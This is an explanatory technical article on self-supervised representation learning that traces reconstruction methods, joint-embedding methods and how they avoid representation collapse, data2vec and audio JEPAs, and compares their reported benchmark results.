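# Joint-embedding predictive architectures: learning by predicting representations instead of pixels or tokens

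## Background: predicting the input and matching representations, up to 2021

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a design for training neural networks. It hides part of an input, such as a block of an image or a stretch of video, and trains one network to predict another network's representation of that part, which is a list of numbers rather than the missing pixels or words. Yann LeCun proposed the design under this name in 2022, and research groups have since built versions for images, video and text.

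Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) combine two older approaches. Reconstruction trains a network to fill in missing pieces of the input, and joint embedding trains a network to give matching representations to two altered copies of the same image. By the end of 2021 both worked well on images, but they had different strengths. A JEPA hides part of the input, as in reconstruction, and uses a representation as the target, as in joint embedding. Pixels and words are fixed targets, but the network being trained produces the representations, so they can degenerate. The main questions are when predicting representations works better than predicting the raw input, and why text has been so much harder than images.

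### Encoders, tokens and masks

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, often several hundred numbers long, called a representation or embedding. An encoder is good if a simple procedure can extract useful facts from its vectors, such as which animal a photograph shows. Human labels are expensive, so the methods below are self-supervised, meaning they derive the training task from the data instead of from labels.

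Most of the encoders here are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In every layer, self-attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. In text, the tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts an image into square patches and uses each patch as a token. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in a 14-by-14 grid. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding that marks the patch's place in the grid. The common sizes are ViT-Base (86 million weights), ViT-Large (307 million) and ViT-Huge (632 million).

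Masking means removing some of the tokens, or replacing them with a learned placeholder (a mask token), and training the network to predict something about the missing content.

### Three ways to test an encoder

The usual benchmark for images is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and where random guessing scores 0.1%. Researchers commonly score encoders in three ways, which can rank the same encoders differently.

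A linear probe trains a single linear layer on the output of a frozen encoder, so it can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from that output.

An attentive probe also freezes the encoder, but it uses attention to learn how heavily to weight each patch vector instead of averaging them all. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) tested the same frozen video encoder both ways on Kinetics-400, a set of clips labelled by action. Accuracy was 56.7% with averaging and 73.7% with attentive pooling, a 17-point difference due entirely to the pooling method.

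Fine-tuning unfreezes the encoder and trains all the weights on the labelled task. It measures how good a starting point the encoder is for that training, which is not quite the same as how good its representations are.

### Predicting the missing input

The template for reconstruction came from work on language. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer trained on unlabelled text to predict masked tokens from the words on both sides. Typically 15% of the tokens are masked. For each one, the network outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the loss is small when the true token gets a high probability. After this pre-training, BERT set new records on eleven language tasks with one extra output layer and some fine-tuning.

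Images have no ready-made vocabulary of patches, so applying the recipe to them means choosing what the network should predict. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) argued in *BEiT* that predicting pixels wastes the network's capacity on fine texture and on relations between neighbouring patches. In BEiT, a separate network, already trained to compress and rebuild images, assigns each patch one of 8,192 discrete codes, or visual tokens. BEiT masks about 40% of the patches, in blocks, and the transformer predicts the codes of the missing ones, much as BERT predicts words. With 300 pre-training passes over ImageNet, predicting codes led to 82.86% accuracy after fine-tuning. Predicting pixels led to 81.04%, below the 81.8% of a standard ViT-Base with no pre-training.

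About five months later, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that predicting pixels could work well after all, with nearly everything else in the method changed. The method, MAE, removes a random 75% of the patches, and the encoder processes only the remaining 49, with no mask tokens. A second, much smaller transformer, the decoder, then takes the encoded patches, plus mask tokens for the missing ones, and predicts pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. The decoder is discarded after training. A ViT-Huge trained this way reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning at higher resolution, the best result at the time among methods that used only ImageNet data.

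Images need a higher masking ratio than text because they are more redundant. Text is dense with meaning, so predicting even a few missing words is demanding, but a network can fill in one missing image patch by extending lines and textures from its neighbours. Removing three quarters of the patches blocks that shortcut. The decoder matters for a related reason. Pixels are less meaningful to predict than words, and the last layers of a network that outputs pixels specialise in producing them. An eight-layer decoder takes on that specialisation in place of the encoder. He and colleagues found that it raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% compared with a one-layer decoder, while fine-tuning accuracy hardly changed (84.8% to 84.9%).

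They also repeated BEiT's comparison within their own design. Predicting BEiT's codes instead of pixels brought no advantage once they normalised the pixels by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A target that kept only the 96 largest principal components of each patch, and so discarded fine detail, did slightly worse than plain pixels, the opposite of what BEiT's argument implies. Across the two papers, whether pixels were a bad target depended on the masking ratio, the decoder and the normalisation, so later comparisons of targets can mislead if they fix these at settings that suit one target.

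### Matching two altered copies, and collapse

Joint embedding starts with two altered copies, or views, of the same input. For a photograph of a dog, each view might be randomly cropped, flipped, shifted in colour and slightly blurred. Both still show the same dog, so an encoder that captures what the picture shows should give them about the same representation.

An encoder can give two views of an image matching representations without capturing anything about the image. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers per image. For two views of a cat it gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and for two views of a truck (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). It separates cats from trucks, and its loss, the squared distance within each pair, is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Another encoder that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every image has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, but is useless. This failure, in which the encoder gives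 the same or nearly the same representation to every input, is called collapse.

A constant representation cannot bring the reconstruction loss to zero, because the target pixels are fixed. Suppose the missing patch is black (0) in one image and white (1) in another. With a constant representation, the decoder must make the same guess for both. The best single guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on each image.

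Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He demonstrated the collapse in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) with SimSiam, a minimal method that matches two views. When they removed only the stop-gradient (explained below), the loss quickly fell to its minimum possible value, the outputs became constant, and accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance.

Until 2020, the usual way to keep an encoder from giving every image the same representation was contrastive learning. It trains the encoder to pull together the representations of two views of one image and push apart those of different images, which a constant encoder can't do. But the method needs many different images to compare, so it requires very large training batches or a large store of old representations. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method that doesn't push different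 images apart.

### Predictor, stop-gradient and moving average

BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill and colleagues froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. The first network scored 1.4% on a linear probe, and the second scored 18.8%. Repeating this step, with each improved network providing the targets for the next, might keep raising the quality of the representation.

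BYOL makes that process continuous. It keeps two copies of the network, a student with weights $\theta$ and a teacher with weights $\xi$ (called "online" and "target" in the paper). One training step runs as follows.

1. Alter an image in two ways, giving views $v$ and $v'$.
2. The student's encoder processes $v$. A small network, the projector, shortens the result to a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, and another small network, the predictor $q$, turns $z$ into a guess $q(z)$.
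3. The teacher's encoder and projector process $v'$ and produce the target $z'$. The teacher has no predictor.
4. Scale both vectors to length one. The loss is the squared distance between them.
5. Apply the stop-gradient: treat $z'$ as a constant, so that gradient descent changes only $\theta$. The student can move towards the target, but the loss cannot pull the target towards the student.
6. Update the teacher by an exponential moving average (EMA): $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$.

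BYOL then swaps the two views, computes the loss again, and adds the two losses. The rate $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 over training, so the teacher at first moves 0.4% of the way towards the student at each step, and by the end it stops moving.

With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, BYOL scored 74.3% on the ImageNet linear probe, ahead of the contrastive methods of the time and close to the 76.5% of a comparable network trained on labels. In shorter runs, Grill and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. The full method scored 72.5%, and accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the separate teacher. Accuracy also depended on how fast the teacher was updated. It was at least 68% with $\tau$ between 0.9 and 0.999, but 0.3% when the teacher copied the student at every step.

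### Why the defence might work

BYOL's loss allows a constant encoder, since the loss would be zero if both networks output the same vector for every image. Grill and colleagues argue that training does not reach this solution because of the predictor.

Hold the encoder and the teacher fixed for a moment and ask for the best possible predictor. Under squared error, the best guess at $z'$ given $z$ is the conditional mean, $q^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[z' \mid z]$. The error left over is the variance of the target that $z$ leaves unexplained:

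$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q^*(z) - z'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z'_i \mid z)\Big].$$

Because the predictor is at its optimum, small changes in it have no first-order effect on the loss, so the encoder's gradient is the gradient of this leftover variance. Discarding information can never reduce a conditional variance. If $z$ is constant, the leftover variance is largest, equal to the target's full variance. Under these conditions the encoder lowers the loss by keeping information about the target.

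Bardes and colleagues adapt the argument to V-JEPA, their video method, which uses absolute instead of squared error. The best guess changes from the mean to the median. To see why, nudge a guess upwards by a tiny amount: the error grows for every possible target below the guess and shrinks for every one above it, so the guess is best when half the probability lies on each side. If the target is 1, 2 or 9 with equal chances, squared error favours a guess of 4 and absolute error a guess of 2. Write $Y$ for the teacher's representation of the hidden part and $E_\theta(x)$ for the student's representation of the visible part. The optimal predictor outputs $\mathrm{median}(Y \mid E_\theta(x))$, and the encoder's gradient becomes

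$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,|P^*(E_\theta(x)) - Y| = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{MAD}(Y \mid E_\theta(x)),$$

where MAD stands for the average distance of the target from its conditional median. (The paper's name for it is "median absolute deviation", although the quantity in the equation is an average.)

While the teacher is fixed, collapse increases the prediction error. Suppose the teacher outputs 0 for cats and 10 for trucks, and the two are equally common. If the student distinguishes them, the predictor can match both targets with zero error. If the student's output is constant, the predictor must make the same guess for both, and any guess between 0 and 10 has an average absolute error of 5.

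This argument depends on the teacher holding still. If the teacher's outputs also shrink towards a constant, the penalty for collapse shrinks with them, and the state in which both networks are constant remains a perfectly good solution, as Grill and colleagues acknowledge. They hypothesize that this solution is unstable, so that training moves away from it. Their hypothesis assumes that the predictor is optimal throughout, which no real predictor is. Their derivation also leaves out the scaling to length one and the swap of views, and Bardes and colleagues leave out the predictor's information about position and treat representations as single numbers.

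A further hypothesis is that the moving average helps because a slow teacher gives the predictor time to keep up and so stay close to its optimum. If so, keeping the predictor near its optimum in another way should make the moving average unnecessary, and there is some decent evidence that it does. Grill and colleagues removed the average, copied the student's weights directly into the teacher, and raised the predictor's learning rate tenfold. Accuracy was 66.6%, against 5.5% with the normal learning rate. SimSiam also works without a moving average. So the moving average is helpful, but the predictor and the stop-gradient seem to be the essential parts.

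A later analysis, *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), offers another explanation, that one component of the gradient pushes representations away from their common centre. By this account, a mirrored version of SimSiam collapses because the same component there points towards the centre. The two explanations may be compatible, but neither proves that training on real images avoids collapse. Both also concern only total collapse, in which the encoder's output is constant. An encoder can avoid this and still use only a few of its available directions, and the variance argument does not determine how many will survive. Much later work, including LeJEPA, constrains the representations explicitly instead of preventing collapse indirectly.

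### DINO, and where things stood in 2021

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which has no predictor. The student and teacher have the same architecture, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed number of dimensions, and a cross-entropy loss trains the student to match the teacher's distribution. The teacher receives only two large crops of the image. The student receives those and several small crops, so the student must infer from a small part of the image what the teacher computes from most of it.

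DINO has no predictor and instead prevents collapse by centring and sharpening the teacher's output. Caron and colleagues distinguish two forms of collapse, one in which a single dimension dominates for every image and one in which all dimensions are equally likely for every image. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which stops any single dimension from dominating but pushes the output towards a uniform distribution. Sharpening has the opposite effect because it uses a low temperature in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, to concentrate the distribution. Training is stable with both, but if either is missing, the student's and the teacher's outputs converge on a constant.

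This balance still depends on the slow teacher. With a teacher that copies the student at each step, DINO scores 0.1%, and adding a predictor to the complete method changes little. So the optimal-predictor argument cannot explain in general why self-taught networks avoid collapse. Caron and colleagues propose that the averaged teacher also helps by giving the student better targets than the student could produce itself. In their runs, the teacher outperforms the student throughout training, as averages of several models often do.

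Using DINO's frozen representations and patches of 8 pixels, a ViT-Base reached 80.1% on the linear probe. A ViT-Small reached 78.3% without a trained classifier, by a vote among the 20 most similar training images. The network's attention also followed the outlines of objects, although DINO was trained without labels. Caron and colleagues turned the final layer's attention into rough masks and compared them with hand-drawn ones. The overlap was 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for the same architecture trained on labels.

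Here are the three image transformers on equal terms, as far as that is possible: ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches, pre-training on ImageNet without its labels.

| Method | What the network predicts | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | a teacher's output for another view | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| BEiT | visual tokens | 56.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | pixels | 68.0% | 83.6% |

The fine-tuning scores were compiled by He and colleagues. The linear scores for DINO and BEiT come from Bao and colleagues, and the one for MAE comes from Assran and colleagues (2023), *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, the paper on I-JEPA, the image version of a JEPA. The test recipes differ somewhat, so differences of about a point mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. DINO leads by ten points or more when the models are frozen. After fine-tuning, the three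 are within a point of each other, and DINO comes last.

The matching methods' lead on the linear probe depends partly on the test itself. Bao and colleagues point out that DINO trains a summary vector for the whole image, which is what a linear classifier needs, while BEiT trains only patch vectors. When He and colleagues froze most of an MAE encoder (ViT-Large) and tuned only its last layer, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, and MAE overtook MoCo v3, a contrastive method that had beaten it on the linear probe. Much of the information was already in the encoder's output, but in a form that a single linear layer could not use. On object detection, where fine-tuning is standard, MAE and BEiT were clearly ahead of MoCo v3. Still, the matching methods had an advantage for anyone who wanted one frozen encoder for many tasks or had few labels, because their features were easier to use without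 fine-tuning.

The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the alterations, which people design by hand. With random crops alone, BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%, and that of SimCLR, a contrastive method, fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. Two crops of one photograph have similar colours, so a contrastive method can match them by colour alone, and its designers add colour distortion to prevent this. But each such choice determines in advance what the encoder should ignore. Ignoring colour does no harm in telling cats from trucks but might do a lot in judging whether fruit is ripe. Assran and colleagues note that classifying an image and outlining the objects in it require ignoring different things, and that alterations designed for images do not carry over to sound. Grill and colleagues had already acknowledged that designing suitable alterations for audio, video or text would take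 "significant effort and expertise". The extra views also take computing time. Adding ten small crops per image raised DINO's training time from 46 to 73 hours and its accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1%.

MAE needed little data augmentation. With masking alone, it reached 84.0% accuracy after fine-tuning, against 84.9% with cropping, but its linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.7% without cropping.

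An early result also suggested that the two lines of work could help each other. Bao and colleagues trained one network on BEiT's and DINO's tasks together. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same, but on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel in a scene, the combined network scored 46.85, against 44.65 for BEiT alone and 44.08 for DINO alone. Training ran at about a quarter of BEiT's speed.

### Three designs side by side

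Assran and colleagues divide the options into three architectures. All three relate two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, but differ in where they compare them.

| | Joint embedding | Reconstruction | Joint-embedding prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | two altered views of one image | the visible part and the hidden part | the visible part and the hidden part |
| The loss compares | two representations | the network's output and the raw $y$ | a predicted representation and the representation of $y$ |
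| Extra information for the prediction | usually none | where the missing pieces were | where the missing pieces were |
| Can a constant encoder reach zero loss? | yes | no | yes |
| Dependence on hand-made alterations | heavy | light | light |
| Examples | BYOL, DINO | BERT, BEiT, MAE | I-JEPA, V-JEPA |

*From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) uses the same three categories, which it calls alignment, reconstruction and predictive representation learning. These categories overlap, because BYOL already predicts one representation from another and has the predictor, stop-gradient and moving average that I-JEPA and V-JEPA use to avoid collapse.

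The most important difference is in the third row. BYOL's predictor receives no information about how the two views differ, such as whether one is greener or shows the left half of the scene, so the loss is lowest when the representation drops whatever the alterations change. A JEPA's predictor receives the location of the hidden block. The encoder can then keep details that vary from place to place, because the predictor can use the location to work out which of them belong there. Since the target is a representation, the teacher can also leave out detail that can't be predicted from the visible part, such as the exact texture of grass, whereas a pixel loss penalizes errors in that detail too.

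## data2vec, 2022: one objective for speech, images and text

By the start of 2022, self-supervised learning used different training targets for text, images and speech. Text encoders predicted missing words. Image encoders predicted pixels or visual tokens, or matched two views of a picture. Speech has no ready-made vocabulary, so the leading speech methods built one. wav2vec 2.0 learned a set of discrete sound units during training and was trained to pick the right unit for a masked stretch of sound from among wrong ones. HuBERT grouped sound features into clusters, learned to predict the cluster of each masked stretch, and then repeated the clustering using features from the trained network.

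In February 2022, a few months before LeCun named the JEPA, *data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu et al., 2022) replaced all of these targets with one. A student network predicts a teacher network's representation of the missing part of the input, whether that input is an image, a speech recording or a sentence. The researchers still trained a separate network for each kind of data, so the networks share an objective but not weights.

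### How data2vec works

For a single input, training goes like this.

1. Turn the input into a sequence of vectors, one per token, with an input encoder suited to the data.
2. Replace some of the vectors with a learned mask token. The student, an ordinary transformer with 12 or 24 layers, processes the whole sequence, mask tokens included.
3. Give the teacher the same sequence with nothing masked. The teacher has the student's architecture, and its weights $\xi$ are a moving average of the student's weights $\theta$.
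4. At each masked position $t$, take the teacher's output from each of its top $K$ layers, normalise each output, and average them. The average, $y_t$, is the target.
5. Compare the student's output $f_t(x)$ with $y_t$ at the masked positions only, and adjust $\theta$ to shrink the difference.
6. Update the teacher's weights by the same moving-average rule as in BYOL, with rate $\tau$.

The comparison in step 5 uses the smooth L1 loss, which squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones. For each number in the vector,

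$$\ell(y, f) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(y-f)^2}{2\beta} & \text{if } |y-f| \le \beta \\[2mm] |y-f| - \dfrac{\beta}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 2$, an error of 1 gives a loss of 0.25 and an error of 10 gives a loss of 9, whereas the squared formula would give 25 for the larger error. A few very large errors therefore have less influence on training. Six variants of the loss gave speech error rates between 16.8% and 17.3%, so the choice mattered little in practice.

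data2vec has a slow teacher, like BYOL, which guards against collapse in much the same way, but the task is different. BYOL gives its two networks different alterations of an image and compares only their final outputs. In data2vec, both networks receive the same version of the image, and the student's is missing some patches. data2vec also has no separate predictor transformer. The student encodes the visible tokens and estimates the masked ones in a single pass.

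The teacher's self-attention covers the entire input, so its vector for one position also carries information about the rest. Baevski and colleagues call these targets contextualised. BERT's target for a masked "bank" is the same vocabulary entry whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, but data2vec's target vector differs between the two. A plain grey patch has the same pixels on an elephant as on a road, but the teacher's vectors for the two can differ. The targets also have no fixed list of possible values, whereas BEiT's come from a set of 8,192 codes.

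### What still depended on the data

The researchers set nearly everything except the objective separately for each kind of data. These are the settings for the smaller (Base) models, which have 12 layers.

| | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoder | linear layer on 16-by-16-pixel patches | seven convolutional layers on the raw waveform, 50 vectors per second | a learned vector for each of 50,000 word pieces |
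| Masking | blocks of at least 16 patches, 60% in total | spans of ten vectors (0.2 seconds), about 49% in total | single tokens, 15% in total |
| Layers averaged ($K$) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Normalisation of targets | layer | instance | layer |
| Loss | smooth L1, $\beta=2$ | squared error | smooth L1, $\beta=4$ |
| Teacher's rate $\tau$ | 0.9998 throughout | 0.999 to 0.9999 over 30,000 updates | 0.999 to 0.9999 over 100,000 updates |

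Several of the differences come from how much neighbouring tokens resemble each other, which is also why images need more masking than text. A 20-millisecond slice of speech sounds much like the slices on either side, so the masks must cover longer spans. Shortening the speech spans from ten vectors to five raised the error rate from 17.1% to 22.1%. Raising or lowering the masking rate changed the error rate by at most 0.2 points.

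The same resemblance explains the two kinds of normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each vector separately, so a representation that hardly changes over time stays that way. Instance normalisation rescales each dimension across the whole recording, which stretches small differences between moments to a standard size.

### Results on images and speech

For images, data2vec pre-trained ViT-Base and ViT-Large on ImageNet without labels. After fine-tuning, they reached 84.2% and 86.6% accuracy. MAE had reached 83.6% and 85.9% with the same two model sizes, and BEiT 83.2% and 85.2%. The next-best single-network method for ViT-Base was MaskFeat, which predicts hand-designed image features and reached 84.0%.

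These leads are small, and it's hard to credit them to the target alone. data2vec masked blocks of patches, while MAE masks random patches. It also added colour changes to the images, and its ViT-Base trained for 800 passes over the data, compared with MAE's 1,600. The scores measure only how well the network fine-tunes. Assran and colleagues later ran a linear probe, which tests the frozen features, for their comparison with I-JEPA.

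The speech experiment is a cleaner test. The Base model used wav2vec 2.0's input encoder and masking, so the main change was the objective. Baevski and colleagues pre-trained Base models on 960 hours of audiobooks and Large models on 60,000 hours, then fine-tuned them to transcribe speech with varying amounts of labelled audio. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

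| Labelled speech | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| data2vec Base | 12.3 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 10.3 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| data2vec Large | 8.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

With ten minutes of labels, data2vec cut the Base model's errors by about a fifth. The gain shrinks with more labels, and for Large models it is gone by 100 hours, where several methods perform about equally well, so the better target seems mostly to make up for scarce labels. Even so, the results showed that speech encoders don't need an inventory of discrete sound units, which had taken some effort to build for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

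The method also worked on sounds other than speech. Baevski and colleagues pre-trained a model on AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips from YouTube, and fine-tuned it on 20,000 labelled clips. It scored 34.5 in mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks correct labels above wrong ones, compared with 32.3 for the best comparable method. This run needed extra normalisation to keep training stable.

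### How much the text result shows

For text, Baevski and colleagues trained data2vec with BERT's set-up and retrained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, under the same conditions. They fine-tuned each model on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a standard test of language understanding. They also tested a version of data2vec that masked spans of four tokens instead of single tokens.

| GLUE task | RoBERTa, retrained | data2vec | data2vec, span masking |
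|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 56.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), two test sets | 84.1 / 83.9 | 83.2 / 83.0 | 82.8 / 83.4 |
| RTE (also about what follows from a text) | 69.3 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 90.4 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| MRPC (are these paraphrases?) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| QQP (are these questions duplicates?) | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
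| STS-B (how similar are the sentences?) | 88.9 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| SST (is the review positive?) | 92.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Average | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Average without CoLA | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |

data2vec wins on the average because of one task. Its 5.4-point lead on CoLA adds about 0.7 points to the average, more than three times the overall lead of 0.2. On the other seven tasks it is 0.6 points behind RoBERTa, and the version with span masking exactly ties. That version also had a different learning-rate schedule, and there is no RoBERTa run with spans to compare it with. The scores are averages of five fine-tuning runs on the development sets, which also served to choose the learning rate, so a lead of 0.2 points amounts to a tie.

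On text, data2vec showed that an encoder can learn about as much from a teacher's vectors as from the words themselves. Baevski and colleagues believed it was the first successful language pre-training whose targets were not words, word pieces, characters or bytes. But words were already a good target, and replacing them brought no general gain. Pre-training also took longer, at 69.4 hours against 50.5 for RoBERTa on the same hardware. Experiments in 2026 that applied the JEPA recipe to masked text had much worse results.

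### Which parts of the target matter

In shortened training runs, the researchers built the target by averaging $K$ of the teacher's layers, with $K$ ranging from one to all twelve. Averaging several layers beat using the top layer alone for all three kinds of data, by a lot in speech and text and by a little in images. Using all twelve was only slightly worse than using the best $K$. The idea of averaging layers came partly from wav2vec 2.0, whose middle layers are more useful for later tasks than its top ones.

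The researchers also limited the teacher's attention at each position to a window around it during pre-training, then restored access to the full input for fine-tuning. Results improved as the window widened and were best with the full input. This supports using contextualised targets, but they report the test only for speech and images, so it doesn't cover text, where words with several meanings are the most intuitive argument for context.

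The largest effect came from where in each layer the researchers read the target. A transformer layer applies self-attention and adds its input back to the result (a residual connection), then does the same with a feed-forward network. Speech models that predicted the output of the feed-forward network had a word error rate of 13.1%. Reading the target after the feed-forward network's residual connection gave 14.8%, and reading it at the very end of the layer gave 14.5%. Predicting the raw output of self-attention produced a useless model, with an error rate of 100%. The researchers attribute this to the missing residual connection, without which the output mostly describes other positions in the recording.

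So deciding to predict a representation still leaves a lot open. The choice between two targets from the same layer of the same network can determine whether a speech recogniser works well or fails.

### When data2vec collapsed

data2vec's loss contains no term that forbids a constant output, and training did sometimes collapse. A learning rate that was too high, or that rose too quickly at the start, could cause it. So could a value of $\tau$ that was too low: the student collapsed, and the fast-moving teacher followed. Collapse was also more likely when neighbouring targets were strongly correlated and the masks were long, which is the situation in speech. There, Baevski and colleagues prevented it by normalising the targets over the whole recording. For images and text, the moving average was enough.

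Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Clustering Anchors for Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, encountered the same problem with speech. They trained a JEPA on about 50,000 hours of speech, froze it, and trained a small recogniser on its output. The word error rate was 100%, and a linear probe identified the speech sound in a frame only 7.4% of the time. To address this, they added a fixed target. Before training the JEPA, they fitted a statistical model with 1,024 clusters to spectrograms, which record how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The student then learned to predict both the teacher's representation and the probability that each masked frame belonged to each cluster. They reduced the weight on the cluster task from 1.0 to 0.01 over training.

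With the fixed target, two encoders had error rates of 28.68% and 29.18%, compared with 33.22% for a baseline that learned from hard cluster labels. The last hundredth of weight was necessary, because the representations collapsed when the researchers let it fall to zero. These error rates are far higher than data2vec's, but the tests differ, since Ioannides and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and used no language model to correct the output.

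Speech does not always need a fixed anchor, since data2vec learned from it without one. The loss that Ioannides and colleagues give compares the prediction directly with the teacher's output, without the normalisation over the recording that data2vec relied on. That omission, rather than speech itself, may explain why their training failed without an anchor. A run with the normalisation and without the anchor would help to test this.

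### data2vec 2.0

Every training step of data2vec runs two full transformers, and the teacher has to process the entire input. *Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language* (Baevski, Babu and colleagues, December 2022) introduced data2vec 2.0, which keeps the same prediction target but takes less compute to train.

data2vec 2.0 changes the student to encode only the visible tokens, as in MAE. A small convolutional decoder takes these encodings, with random noise in the masked positions, and predicts the teacher's vectors there. The model is effectively a JEPA, since it has an encoder for the visible tokens and a separate, smaller predictor. The loss is plain squared error for speech, images and text.

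The method also reuses the teacher's output. It draws 8 or more different masks for each input and trains the student on all of them against the same targets, which spreads the teacher's computation over many predictions. With batches of only 64 images, increasing the number of masks per image from 2 to 16 raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 points.

Finally, the method chooses which blocks to keep instead of which to hide, so that the student always sees some connected regions. For example, to hide half of a ten-second speech clip, which is 500 vectors, it picks 55 starting points and keeps a block of five vectors around each. Blocks may overlap, so it then hides or restores single vectors at random until exactly 250 remain visible. On ImageNet, keeping blocks gave 84.4% accuracy, hiding blocks 84.1% and random masking 83.7%.

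| | Comparison model | Its pre-training time | data2vec 2.0's time | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (accuracy) | MAE, ViT-Base | 50.7 hours | just over 3 hours | 83.6% and 83.7% |
| Speech (error rate) | wav2vec 2.0 Base | 57.3 hours | 10.6 times shorter | about equal |
| Text (GLUE average) | RoBERTa | 50.5 hours | 28.2 hours | 82.5 and 82.6 |

The number of passes over the data fell even further, from 1,600 to 20 for images, but each pass trains on every image eight times, so hours are a fairer measure. The original data2vec had already achieved part of the saving, reaching 84.0% in 17.8 hours. The speedup was smallest for text, because the original data2vec had been slower than RoBERTa.

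With longer training, data2vec 2.0 reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-Large. In speech, the Large model had an error rate of 3.5% with 960 hours of labeled speech, slightly below wav2vec 2.0's 3.6%. Some of the speech gain came from a new way of encoding position, which lowered the error rate from 11.3% to 10.9% in a separate test.

In a small experiment, Baevski and colleagues compared prediction targets by training the same image network for 100 passes over the data with different losses. Predicting the teacher's vectors gave 84.4% accuracy, or 84.2% without an extra loss on a summary of the whole image. Predicting pixels gave 83.5%, and predicting both gave 84.3%. In this set-up, predicting vectors beat predicting pixels by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and adding pixels did not help.

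That set-up favored predicting representations, though, because the researchers had developed its masking and small decoder for that task. MAE's results had already shown how much pixel prediction depends on such choices. The pixel version also came within 0.1 points of MAE's 83.6% after a sixteenth as many passes over the data. Much of the reduction in passes therefore probably comes from reusing each image under several masks, which also works for pixels.

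### Latent prediction for sound

After I-JEPA appeared in 2023, several groups applied its design to spectrograms, treating them as images with time on one axis and frequency on the other. *A-JEPA* (2023), an early example, started training with random blocks of the spectrogram masked and moved gradually to masks that follow time and frequency. Later work found that sound needs different design choices from photographs.

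Riou, Lattner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Design Choices in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for General Audio Representation Learning*, trained a ViT-Base on AudioSet and tested it with linear classifiers on eight tasks, from identifying speakers to recognising musical genres. Hiding large blocks, which helps I-JEPA a great deal on images, was worse than hiding random patches on seven tasks and equal on the eighth. They attribute this to sounds often spreading over a wide range of frequencies, so it matters less which patches lie next to each other.

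They also tested the teacher's context and got the opposite of data2vec's result. With random masking, scores fell on all eight tasks when the teacher processed the whole spectrogram instead of only the hidden patches. Accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 85.1% on environmental sounds and from 72.2% to 66.4% on emotion in speech. The two experiments differ in input, architecture and test, so they don't strictly contradict each other. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a teacher with the full input puts information about the visible patches into its targets, and the student can match that part without inferring anything about what is missing.

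Tuncay, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-JEPA*, applied I-JEPA to sound with almost no tuning and compared it with data2vec and wav2vec 2.0 on about 20 datasets. With frozen encoders and a linear probe, Audio-JEPA scored 0.553 on one test of musical genre, against 0.334 for data2vec, but only 0.152 on recognising spoken commands, against 0.927. The obvious explanation is that data2vec had trained on speech, and Audio-JEPA on YouTube clips of every kind.

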